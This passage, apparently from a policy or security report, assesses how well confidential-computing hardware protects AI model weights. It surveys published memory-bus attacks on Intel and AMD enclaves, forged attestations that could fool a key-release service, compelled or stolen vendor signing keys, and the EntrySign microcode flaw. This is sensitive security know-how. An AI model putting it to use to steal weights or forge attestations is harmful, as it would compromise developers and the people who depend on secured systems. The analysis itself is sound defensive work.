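These replies are consistent, because an attack that requires reaching a company's servers doesn't refute a design that already assumed attackers couldn't reach them. But the replies also show that the security came largely from that assumption rather than from the chip. They are weak evidence about model weights, because a frontier model could attract a far more determined and better-funded thief than most blockchain services do.

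The Consortium's 2026 paper says that confidential computing does not protect against all physical attacks and depends on the physical security of the data centre. An AI developer can accept these limits and still want the technology, provided that it also pays for that physical security.

### The danger of false confidence

Critics worry about companies selling one layer of security as if it were proof of safety. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from companies large and small that use TEEs. The blog Unmitigated Risk traces part of the problem to Intel's early enclaves, which were designed to protect copyrighted media on desktop computers and were then adopted by cloud companies for servers that many customers share. Attacks on these enclaves began to appear in 2017, two years before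 the industry founded the Consortium to promote the technology.

Claims that invite the mistake are easy to find. In the same article that warns about determined adversaries, VentureBeat says that Vera Rubin turns racks into "cryptographically attested assets". In its 2026 paper, the Consortium promises "cryptographic assurances that no data can be exfiltrated" at Level 3, but admits a few lines later that attestation will not detect an exploit that succeeds after launch. In 2022 the Consortium also listed monitoring of the memory bus among the attacks in scope for confidential computing, though it warned that protection would vary between chips. Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail, an attack that monitors the memory bus, by repeating that such attacks were out of scope.

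False confidence in trusted hardware could leave the weights less safe than before, even if the hardware itself improves security. Suppose, using invented numbers, it halves the chance of theft at any given site. If the developer then feels safe enough to use sites where theft would otherwise be three times as likely, the overall chance rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

Defenders of confidential computing reply that its limits are a reason to describe it accurately, and that leaving the weights in ordinary memory would not help anyone. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* says that the technology "changes the threat model" but does not make a workload invulnerable. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly judges it insufficient on its own to secure a whole system. It advises users to adopt confidential computing only where the benefits exceed the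 development costs, and to include the remaining risks in their threat model.

The reply is convincing about the technology but less reassuring about how people will use it, because the commercial appeal of confidential computing is largely that it makes new deployments possible. Jang describes American plans to export AI systems to data centres in partner countries, where local employees or the host state could threaten the weights. A developer that would once have refused to send its best model there may now agree because the chips can attest to what they are running. It would then rely on the hardware most heavily in the places where a state could most easily get at the machines.

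## Physical access to the server and attacks on encrypted memory

Since 2025, academics have published four attacks on the confidential-computing features of Intel's and AMD's server processors that someone can carry out by opening a server and attaching equipment to it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. TDX and SEV-SNP matter most for AI, because Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

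All four attacks use an interposer on the connection between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the interposer handles only ciphertext. The attacks exploit two decisions about how to use the cipher, without breaking the cipher itself. Those decisions made it practical to encrypt the huge memories of cloud servers.

### Equal values look equal

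A processor encrypts memory in small blocks, commonly of 16 bytes. In these server chips, the ciphertext C of a block depends on the secret key K, the block's physical address A and the plaintext P:

C = E(K, A, P)

Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. When a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the connection twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question and updates it several times (the ciphertexts here are invented and shortened):

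| Write | Hidden value | Address | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 100 | 7F3A |
| 2 | no | 100 | C210 |
| 3 | yes | 100 | 7F3A |
| 4 | yes | 200 | 91E4 |

An eavesdropper without the key can tell that writes 1 and 3 contain the same value, so if he knows the first value, he also knows the third. Including the address in the encryption formula disguises write 4, but it doesn't help when a program keeps writing to the same address. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this weakness as a major root cause of two of the four attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

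Learning that two encrypted values match can be enough to steal a cryptographic key. Signing software often prepares a table of values that anyone can calculate, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) matched the ciphertexts the software read during these lookups against those of the table to work out the secret number. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. The secret number is used for only one signature, but in the common type of signature they attacked, anyone who learns it can calculate the permanent signing key. They needed to watch an Intel machine sign only one attestation.

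Model weights are much harder to read this way. Intel describes the technique as building a dictionary of ciphertexts for "low entropy" data, meaning data with few possible values. At 16-bit precision, a 16-byte block holds eight weights. Even if each weight carried only ten bits of uncertainty, the block would have 2^80 possible values, or about a trillion trillion, and the thief would need a new dictionary for every address. A thief would do better to target a key that gives access to the weights.

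An earlier attack, *HyperTheft* (2024) by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, targeted the weights themselves. It used patterns in deterministic ciphertext to generate substitute weights that behaved much like a protected model's but were not an exact copy. The models were far smaller than a frontier model and ran on the main processor. The attack relied on the server's own software having access to the ciphertext. AMD's newest processors can block that access, but Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker can still observe the ciphertext with an interposer on the memory connection.

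### Old data still decrypts

The processors also lack freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written and not an older valid one. For example, suppose a protected program records whether an administrator may log in:

1. At noon it writes "allowed", and the memory stores the ciphertext 7F3A.
2. At one o'clock it writes "revoked", which encrypts to C210. An interposer stops this write from reaching the memory, which still holds 7F3A.
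3. At two o'clock it reads the record back. The processor decrypts 7F3A with the right key and the right address, gets "allowed", and lets the administrator in.

The attacker didn't have to read or forge anything. He only had to keep a genuine ciphertext in place after it should have disappeared.

The known remedy for both problems is to mix a count of the writes, n, into the encryption, so that C = E(K, A, n, P). Writing "yes" twice would then produce two different ciphertexts, and a value left over from write 1 would fail when the processor expected write 2. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, and Sakurai notes that it resisted this class of attack. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

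Keeping counters for all of a server's memory takes a lot of space and time. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change of design raised the amount of memory Intel could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the amount a processor usually fetches at once, and an eight-byte counter for each would take up 128 gigabytes. The counters would have to sit in the same exposed memory, where an attacker could replay them too, so the processor would need further counters to check the first set, and so on up to a few that fit on the chip. If each counter covered eight below it, a terabyte would need about twelve layers, and each layer can mean another trip to memory. Intel and AMD therefore gave up some protection so that they could encrypt more memory with less delay, which was reasonable for customers who trusted the building their servers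 were in.

### Four attacks in about a year

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped the memory connection in 2020 with an attack called Membuster, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The processor does not encrypt memory addresses, so they could watch which addresses a protected program used and infer its secrets from the pattern. The newer attacks are cheaper and reveal or change much more. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the two most recent generations of server memory.

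| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Physical access and control of the server's software | Up to about $1,000 | Extracted a machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $50 | Redirected protected addresses, which allowed secrets to be extracted and old data to be replayed |
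| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Discarded writes; on TDX, read protected memory and forged a measurement |

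WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the interposer only observes memory traffic. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, WireTap works because Intel's encryption is deterministic. WireTap's researchers came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as did most of TEE.fail's.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an active attack in which the interposer interferes with memory traffic. KU Leuven put the interposer's price at less than 50 euros. The interposer can behave normally at first and start redirecting addresses later, at the "flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Checks made while the server starts up may therefore find nothing wrong.

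Newer servers seemed safer only briefly. On 22 October 2025, the test-equipment company Keysight (2025) explained that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. It added that the researchers had been unable to test TDX because their interposers worked only with DDR4. Six days later, Intel and AMD published their responses to TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both DDR5 and TDX.

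The TEE.fail attack had practical limits. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, and the researchers' equipment could monitor only one of a module's two channels, so they had to modify the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. Their second-hand laboratory equipment was also bulky and could not capture DDR5 traffic at full speed, so they had to slow the memory down, which a defender might notice.

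DDRop removed most of the limits of earlier attacks. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a compact interposer that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from detecting the loss. The parts cost $159 per system when the researchers bought enough for ten, excluding labour and research. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active attack to work on DDR5, and the first to change data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it.

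### What Intel's stronger mode prevents

Intel offers TDX with two levels of protection against tampering. The default is called logical integrity. The optional one, cryptographic integrity, adds a cryptographic check to stored data, so that the processor can notice when someone has altered it using a different key. DDRop's results depend on which mode the server uses:

| DDRop result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
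|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's private memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switch another virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Forge the startup measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Shown | Shown |

All three results start the same way. The processor keeps page tables, which record the physical memory each virtual machine may use. When Intel's trusted firmware sets up a new page table, it first writes blank entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps contents the attacker prepared in advance. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

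In the default mode, the attacker can use this access to corrupt the settings of a victim's virtual machine. The settings are encrypted with a key he doesn't have, so whatever he writes turns into random values when the processor decrypts it. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, so five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The server's operator can then ask the processor for a plaintext copy of the virtual machine's memory. Afterwards the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation looks the same as before.

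If a developer's main processor decrypts the weights before passing them to a GPU, such an attack could expose the weights directly. It could also expose the decryption key, which is much smaller and may stay in memory longer.

Cryptographic integrity should prevent tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but it doesn't stop an attacker from lying about his own. He starts a virtual machine with any software he likes, then replaces its measurement with an approved program's. The processor signs the false measurement with its genuine attestation key. To a key-release service, the attacker's virtual machine looks like the developer's own inference program running on a sound, fully updated machine.

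This weakens the assurance Intel gave after the DDR4 attacks, as reported by Keysight, that the integrity mode mitigated the underlying flaw. A developer should still turn on the stronger mode because it blocks the most direct route to a running model. But it can't be the only safeguard, since a thief who can forge a measurement may not need to touch the running model.

### From the processor's memory to weights on a GPU

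The four attacks target the main processor's memory, while a large model is in the memory of AI accelerators most of the time. Attestation connects the two. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote verifier checks an Nvidia system by combining a signed statement from TDX with a separate report from the GPU. The GPU report may not help much if the TDX statement is false.

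In TEE.fail, researchers extracted a key from an Intel server that still passed as fully up to date. Intel's software uses this key to certify the keys that sign attestations, so the researchers could certify their own keys and sign anything they wanted. They then ran two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, without any protection. Both applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model, still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

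For this, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models, illustrates why that could work. It makes the protected virtual machine responsible for obtaining the GPU's attestation and checking that the GPU has the expected configuration. A thief who has replaced the protected virtual machine with an ordinary one controls the software that should make the check.

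A thief could in principle use the same method to steal model weights. The first three steps below have already worked in public research:

| Step | Publicly shown? |
|---|---|
| Extract an attestation key from a genuine Intel server | Yes |
| Sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine | Yes |
| Add a genuine GPU attestation from another computer | Yes |
| Persuade an AI developer's key-release service to send the weight-decryption key | No |
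| Decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights | No, but this needs no further attack once the thief has the key and the file |

The fourth step depends on how the developer has set up its key-release service. The service requires an approved measurement, but measurements aren't secret. If the developer publishes its source code for auditing, a thief can also use it to calculate the right value. If the thief can reach the service and it accepts any genuine Intel processor, the forged attestation should pass.

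A thief can take the attestation key from a server he bought and use it against a service anywhere in the world, which Keysight calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each Intel server has its own key, so a leak compromises the identity of only one processor, but a verifier can't tell whether that processor or a thief produced a particular signature.

The vendor can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft, which academic researchers would report but a state would keep secret. Revocation is even less useful against DDRop, because an attacker who can forge the measurement doesn't have to steal a key.

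Some designs that don't rely on the GPU's protection keep the secrets in the main processor's TEE and send disguised calculations to an ordinary GPU. This leaves the secrets in the memory that these interposers target, and the disguises have had problems too. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines Soter, which hides test calculations among the real ones to detect a GPU that returns false results. By comparing two sets of the TEE's outputs, an attacker could identify the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with the rest. The attack corrupts a model's answers without stealing the model, but it also shows that reusing secret material can expose it.

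An accelerator that can attest to itself would solve this problem better, because false evidence about the main processor would no longer help the thief. Blackwell can't attest to itself without the main processor's TEE.

### Accepting only registered machines

After TEE.fail, some operators of systems that depend on TEEs began to check where a processor was as well as whether it was genuine. Chuang and colleagues describe one version in which the verifier checks for evidence that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and a stricter one in which it accepts only specific processors on an approved list.

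Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, is a simple way to keep such a list. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, and the organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate containing it. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from another server fails this check because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

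Intel and AMD offer similar features. Intel's attestation software includes Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Intel proposes as a countermeasure to physical attacks. AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud providers.

A developer releasing a key worth billions of dollars has little reason not to require server registration. It knows which servers it uses, and the 5-millisecond delay is negligible compared with the time needed to load a large model. Registration forces the thief to attack one of the developer's own machines, which is much harder than attacking one he bought.

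However, registration doesn't protect the registered machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's servers, including by tampering with them in the supply chain. An attacker who fits DDRop to a registered server can forge a measurement that carries the right identifier. The method also requires the developer to trust whoever runs the building. A developer that uses its own data centre doesn't have to trust anyone new, but one that rents servers has to trust the cloud provider again.

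### What remains undemonstrated

No one is publicly known to have used these attacks to steal a commercial AI model. The TEE.fail attack passed the attestation check for an application that gives users access to a language model, but did not obtain a frontier developer's weight-decryption key. Its results on AMD were narrower than those on Intel. It extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine, but the paper reports no theft of AMD's own attestation key.

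There also appears to be no published attack that physically reads weights out of an accelerator's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which programs may access their memory but leave the contents in plaintext, because encrypting and decrypting on every access would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100, a Hopper chip, but says that the newer B100, a Blackwell chip, does encrypt its memory. The two papers contradict each other about Blackwell, and neither reports a physical test that would settle the matter, so a cautious developer should assume that the weights are in plaintext.

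The main obstacle to reading an accelerator's memory with an interposer is probably how the chips are built. Ordinary server memory comes in modules that plug into slots, and an interposer can be inserted between the two. An accelerator's memory sits in the same sealed package as its processor, with very short and dense connections between them. Reading that memory would probably mean opening the package without destroying it, which takes far more skill and equipment than inserting an interposer.

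The closest published result is the *Hermes Attack* (2021), in which Zhu and colleagues tapped the link between a main processor and a GPU, outside the chip package, and reconstructed complete neural networks from the unencrypted traffic. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode now encrypts that link, so the same method should no longer work when the mode is on.

The absence of a published attack is decent evidence that criminals and most intelligence agencies can't read accelerator memory today. It is much weaker evidence that the most capable states can't, because they can afford laboratories for taking chips apart and don't publish what they learn there. Academics also have less reason to attempt such a difficult project while the main processor is easier to attack.

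### Intel's and AMD's response

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but don't regard them as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on scope and, in its announcement, listed the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms.

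The companies treat software attacks very differently from physical ones. *SKYFALL* showed that malicious software on an AMD server could extract data from a protected virtual machine, and AMD gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Such attacks remain a serious problem. *Mior* (2026), another attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access, lets whoever controls the server's software read protected memory or forge valid attestations. But AMD accepts responsibility for such flaws, so customers can at least expect it to try to fix them.

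Intel and AMD have a fair argument, because they had excluded physical attacks in published documents years before TEE.fail, and no affordable server chip can resist every attacker who has soldering tools and unlimited time. Adding freshness to memory encryption would also slow every customer's work to protect against an attack that most of them will never face.

Critics think excluding physical attacks conflicts with what the industry sells. Schneier on Security argues that people with physical access are exactly the ones secure enclaves are supposed to keep out. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose employees can open the machines.

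Intel and AMD leave protection against physical attacks to the data centre. Nvidia's threat model also excludes these attacks, as do some of the research designs built on these products. *PAL*M*, for instance, does not cover interposers on the memory connection or physical swapping of GPUs. A developer who combines an Intel or AMD processor, an Nvidia GPU and such a design still has no hardware protection against someone who opens the server, so the site has to provide all of it.

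### A guarded site and an open one

DDRop and TEE.fail both require the attacker to fit the interposer and control the server's software. In a guarded building that admits few people and monitors its servers closely, a state has to do both unnoticed. If it had a one-in-three chance of each, and the two were independent, it would succeed one time in nine. They may not be independent, since a recruited administrator could both change the software and let a technician in. Even so, encrypted memory is useful at such a site because it forces the thief to combine two operations.

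The guards are less useful if someone fitted the interposer while the server was in transit. They do not protect against the use of a key stolen from another server unless the developer accepts only registered machines.

At an ordinary commercial data centre, the same organisation often controls both the software and physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians and other insiders as possible attackers, along with governments and law enforcement agencies that compel the operator to give them access. After a single brief visit, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

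Compelled access is an especially important risk for weights kept abroad. The host state can order the operator to open the building and hand over control of the servers, and could probably forbid the operator from telling the developer. A TEE on the main processor provides very little protection against that state, even if the staff are trustworthy. It still helps against a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the server room.

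Weights are even less secure on a customer's own premises, because the customer controls both the hardware and the software. A developer that ships encrypted weights there is relying on the customer's honesty or fear of being caught. That may be reasonable with a bank that has signed a contract, but much less so with a company that a hostile state can influence.

### Why the low price matters less to a state

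News reports about these attacks tend to emphasise the cost of the equipment, which is important for most users of confidential computing. Earlier estimates put a setup for tapping memory at around $170,000, and some companies argued that such attacks required expensive equipment and carefully controlled laboratory conditions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a hobbyist could do it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. A dishonest technician or a small criminal group can now attempt such an attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues have also released DDRop's designs and firmware, so others don't have to repeat the engineering.

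The price of the equipment was never a barrier for a state. Even $170,000 is less than 2% of the $10 million that RAND allows for a single OC4 operation, and less than 0.02% of an OC5 budget. A leading state could have bought the equipment as easily in 2020 as in 2026. Its larger obstacles are recruiting someone with access, taking over the server's software and avoiding detection, which cheaper circuit boards do little to ease.

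How long the weakness lasts matters much more. A state that finds a software flaw may lose it when the vendor issues a patch, perhaps in the middle of an operation. But TEE.fail reports that Intel said it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The weakness will therefore last as long as the servers do, and a state can spend years placing an agent in a data centre and still expect the technique to work.

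New processors could eventually close the gap, though Sakurai thinks that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop both work on TDX. A fix would have to encrypt a repeated value differently each time and detect stale values across terabytes of memory, without slowing the machine so much that customers turn the protection off. Developers would then have to replace their servers and stop releasing keys to the old ones.

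## Compelled vendors, stolen keys and false attestation

A state could steal the weights even if nobody could tap the processor, because the key-release service identifies machines only by their signatures. Anyone who controls the right signing key can impersonate an approved machine.

Three different powers could get a thief past this check:

| Power | Who normally holds it | What a thief could do with it |
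|---|---|---|
| Signing attestations | The chip vendor, which vouches for each chip's attestation key, and the chip itself | Make an unprotected computer look like an approved TEE |
| Signing firmware or microcode | The chip vendor | Make a genuine chip run code that switches off its protections |
| Editing key-release policy | The developer's administrators, and often the cloud provider | Tell the service to release the key to a machine of the thief's choice |

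Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor. Vendors update it after sale to fix bugs, and the processor accepts an update only if it has a valid signature from the vendor.

### How a false attestation opens the weights elsewhere

A state that has stolen a vendor's signing key, or can make the vendor use it, does not have to extract a key from a chip, as TEE.fail did. It can use an ordinary computer to write a report containing an approved measurement and its own public key, then sign the report with an attestation key certified under the vendor's root. The key-release service replies with the weight-decryption key, encrypted so that only the state can decrypt it.

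The state can then decrypt its copy of the encrypted weights on its own hardware. It may not have needed to break in to get that copy. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a model-licensing design that keeps the encrypted weights in the customer's own storage from the start.

The state never touches the server that runs the model, and the developer's logs show one more routine key release.

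*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a spy agency and a manufacturer from issuing valid attestations together. It adds that they could add a fake TEE to the network but could not necessarily decrypt one that was already running. That limit matters a great deal to someone whose private chats are inside the running TEE, but hardly hinders a weight thief, because the key-release service is designed to give the key to newly started machines.

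The power to sign firmware takes more work to use, because the state still has to get the doctored code onto a chip. To use it on the developer's server, the state needs someone who can install updates there. On a chip the state owns, doctored firmware may be able to make the chip sign false reports, which would let the state sign attestations as well. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, acknowledges this dependence on the vendor: "The model trusts AMD", including its microcode and the firmware of its security processor.

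An attacker can edit the policy without involving the chip vendor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with a key management system, decrypting the weights requires permission instead of knowing the key. This makes the key harder to steal, but anyone who can change the permissions becomes as dangerous as someone who has the key. They list some ordinary ways to gain that ability: social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token or a recruited insider.

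A policy can also be too permissive without any tampering. On Confidential AI's platform, two programs on the same protected server had the same attestation because the hardware measured only what loaded at startup. If the key service had relied on that attestation alone, either program could have fetched the other's secrets, so the company had to give each program its own identity.

### Which states could give the order

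*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential AI audits, says that users can be very confident in a TEE if they trust that the cloud provider and the chipmaker have too little incentive to collude against them. A government order can create that incentive, so it matters which governments could issue one to these companies.

The United States has the most direct reach over chipmakers, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered in California. American courts have ordered companies to hand over keys and to sign software, though none of those companies was a chipmaker. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over the private key protecting all its users' connections. The owner gave it up under threat of daily fines and closed the service. In February 2016 a federal magistrate in California used the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789,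 to order Apple to write and sign software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. A magistrate in New York refused a similar request the same month, so the courts never settled whether the government can compel a company to sign software.

To collect foreign intelligence, the government has been able to use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows it to target only foreigners abroad. The version Congress passed in 2024 covers service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That description fits a cloud host well, but it is doubtful that it covers a chipmaker.

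These powers pose little threat to an American laboratory that fears foreign spies, but a serious one to a laboratory elsewhere that wants to keep its weights from the United States. Sardar (2026), of TU Dresden, cites Europe's dependence on foreign chipmakers as an example of missing accountability in confidential computing. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that the technology alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

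The United Kingdom has a power that looks closer to what a weight thief would want. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judge's approval, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice can require the operator to be able to remove encryption that the operator itself has applied. It can apply to companies and conduct outside the country, and the recipient needs permission to reveal that it exists.

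The government used this power on Apple. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported a secret order for access to the encrypted backups of Apple customers around the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a way to provide that access, and challenged the order. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users.

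The Apple case shows that an ally is willing to give an American company a secret order with worldwide effect. It also shows how such an order can fail, since the news leaked within weeks, Apple resisted and the US government intervened. The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to cover a cloud host, but it is much less clear whether the definition covers a company that certifies chips. Arm, which designs processors, has its headquarters in Cambridge, but other companies make the chips and would normally hold the keys for them.

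**China** imposes the broadest duty on paper. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Intel, AMD and Nvidia have all employed engineers in China, and Intel packages chips in Chengdu. But if a vendor keeps its root keys and signing systems outside China, and doesn't let staff there approve releases, those staff would have little to hand over directly. The state could also put pressure on employees elsewhere through their relatives in China.

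China's rule on software flaws may be more useful to its spies. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, a company that supplies network products must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulations also restrict passing details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. That December, the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly reported the severe Log4j flaw, which one of its engineers had found and reported to the software's American maintainers. The rule doesn't give the state anyone's signing key, but it can give the state early knowledge of a flaw that allows the same attack.

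Other states have jurisdiction over parts of the industry. Intel and Nvidia have large engineering centres in Israel, and Taiwan's TSMC makes AMD's processors and Nvidia's accelerators. A foundry doesn't need a vendor's firmware-signing key to make chips, so control of the foundry is mainly useful for tampering with the hardware. A state's power over a data centre on its territory is easier to use, because an order to the cloud provider can cover both the building and the key-release service.

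No state is publicly known to have made Intel, AMD or Nvidia sign a false attestation or a doctored update. Secrecy rules could hide such a case, so the lack of a public one is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened. The vendors have good reason to resist, because exposure could ruin their confidential-computing business. The state that most worries American laboratories probably can't order an American chipmaker to sign either one, so it would have to recruit an insider or steal the signing key.

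### Keys that states and criminals have stolen

In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. They wanted the secret keys stored on the cards, which would let them decrypt intercepted mobile calls without a phone company's help. Gemalto said there were reasonable grounds to believe the operation had happened, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. Even on Gemalto's account, two leading agencies chose to attack the company that supplied the keys as the easiest way to reach millions of phones.

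Sakurai notes that the vendor of a TEE knows each chip's attestation key, or the secret from which the chip derives it, so a vendor may have records as valuable as Gemalto's. Hackers stole records of this kind in 2011, when they broke into the security company RSA and took data about its SecurID login tokens. An attacker then used the data against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The head of the US National Security Agency later blamed China for the theft from RSA.

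The Microsoft theft of 2023 better shows what can happen after a signing key leaks. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen key to forge login tokens, then read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key was still valid in 2023, and a separate flaw in how tokens were checked let the hackers use it to open business accounts too.

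Microsoft has never established how it lost the key. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* describes the company's first explanation, that a software fault had left the key in a crash dump (a snapshot of memory saved after a system fails). In March 2024 Microsoft said it had not found the key in any crash dump. The following month a US government review board reported that the company had no evidence that a dump had ever contained it.

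The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for detailed logs and noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. An email thief has to keep coming back, which gives the victim several chances to notice, whereas a weight thief with a forged attestation may need to get a key from the key-release service only once.

Chip and computer makers have lost signing keys as well. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, and criminals soon signed malware with them even though both had expired. A year later a ransomware group published keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, including some that Intel's Boot Guard uses to check a machine's startup firmware. None of the lost keys could sign attestations, and no theft of Intel's, AMD's or Nvidia's root attestation signing keys is publicly known. Vendors should guard those root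 keys much more carefully than driver certificates, but a state would also try much harder to get them.

### Forging AMD's microcode signature without the key

A thief doesn't need the vendor's private key if the chip's signature check is flawed. In February 2025 AMD disclosed that Google researchers had found such a flaw, which they called EntrySign, in how its processors check microcode updates. An attacker with administrator rights on a server could use it to load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of a SEV-SNP virtual machine.

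To check a signature, a processor first reduces the signed data to a short fingerprint. This is safe only if nobody can construct different data with the same fingerprint. According to oss-security (2025), a mailing list for security engineers, the flaw came from AMD's use of the CMAC function for this step. CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between people who share a secret key, and it doesn't prevent someone who knows the key from constructing such data. According to TechSpot, the key AMD had used since its first Zen processors was an example printed in a public NIST document. The researchers could therefore make their own microcode pass as AMD's.

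AMD's bulletin lists every generation of its EPYC server processors from the 7001 series to the 9005 series. It dates most of the server fixes to December 2024. In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5, its newest design, to the bulletin, with a fix for Zen 5 servers due that month. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer, so a normal operating-system update isn't enough.

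For about eight years, anyone who noticed the mistake and had administrator rights on the machine could have signed microcode as AMD does. Confidential computing assumes that a hostile cloud operator has those rights. It is not known whether any state noticed the mistake before Google did.

AMD says that a protected virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. That works only if an attacker can't forge the report. To prevent forgery, AMD derives the key that signs a report from a secret seed in the chip and the version of its firmware, so a chip running old firmware can't sign a report that shows a newer version. *Double Blind Evals* relies on this when it says that "a platform cannot misreport what it runs".

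That is no longer true of one generation of processors, AMD's Milan chips (the EPYC 7003 series). For *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers ran their own code on the security processor of a Milan chip with outdated firmware, then used a design oversight to extract the seed. Someone with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, including one released after the attack. The method uses only software, so a hostile cloud operator wouldn't have to open the server.

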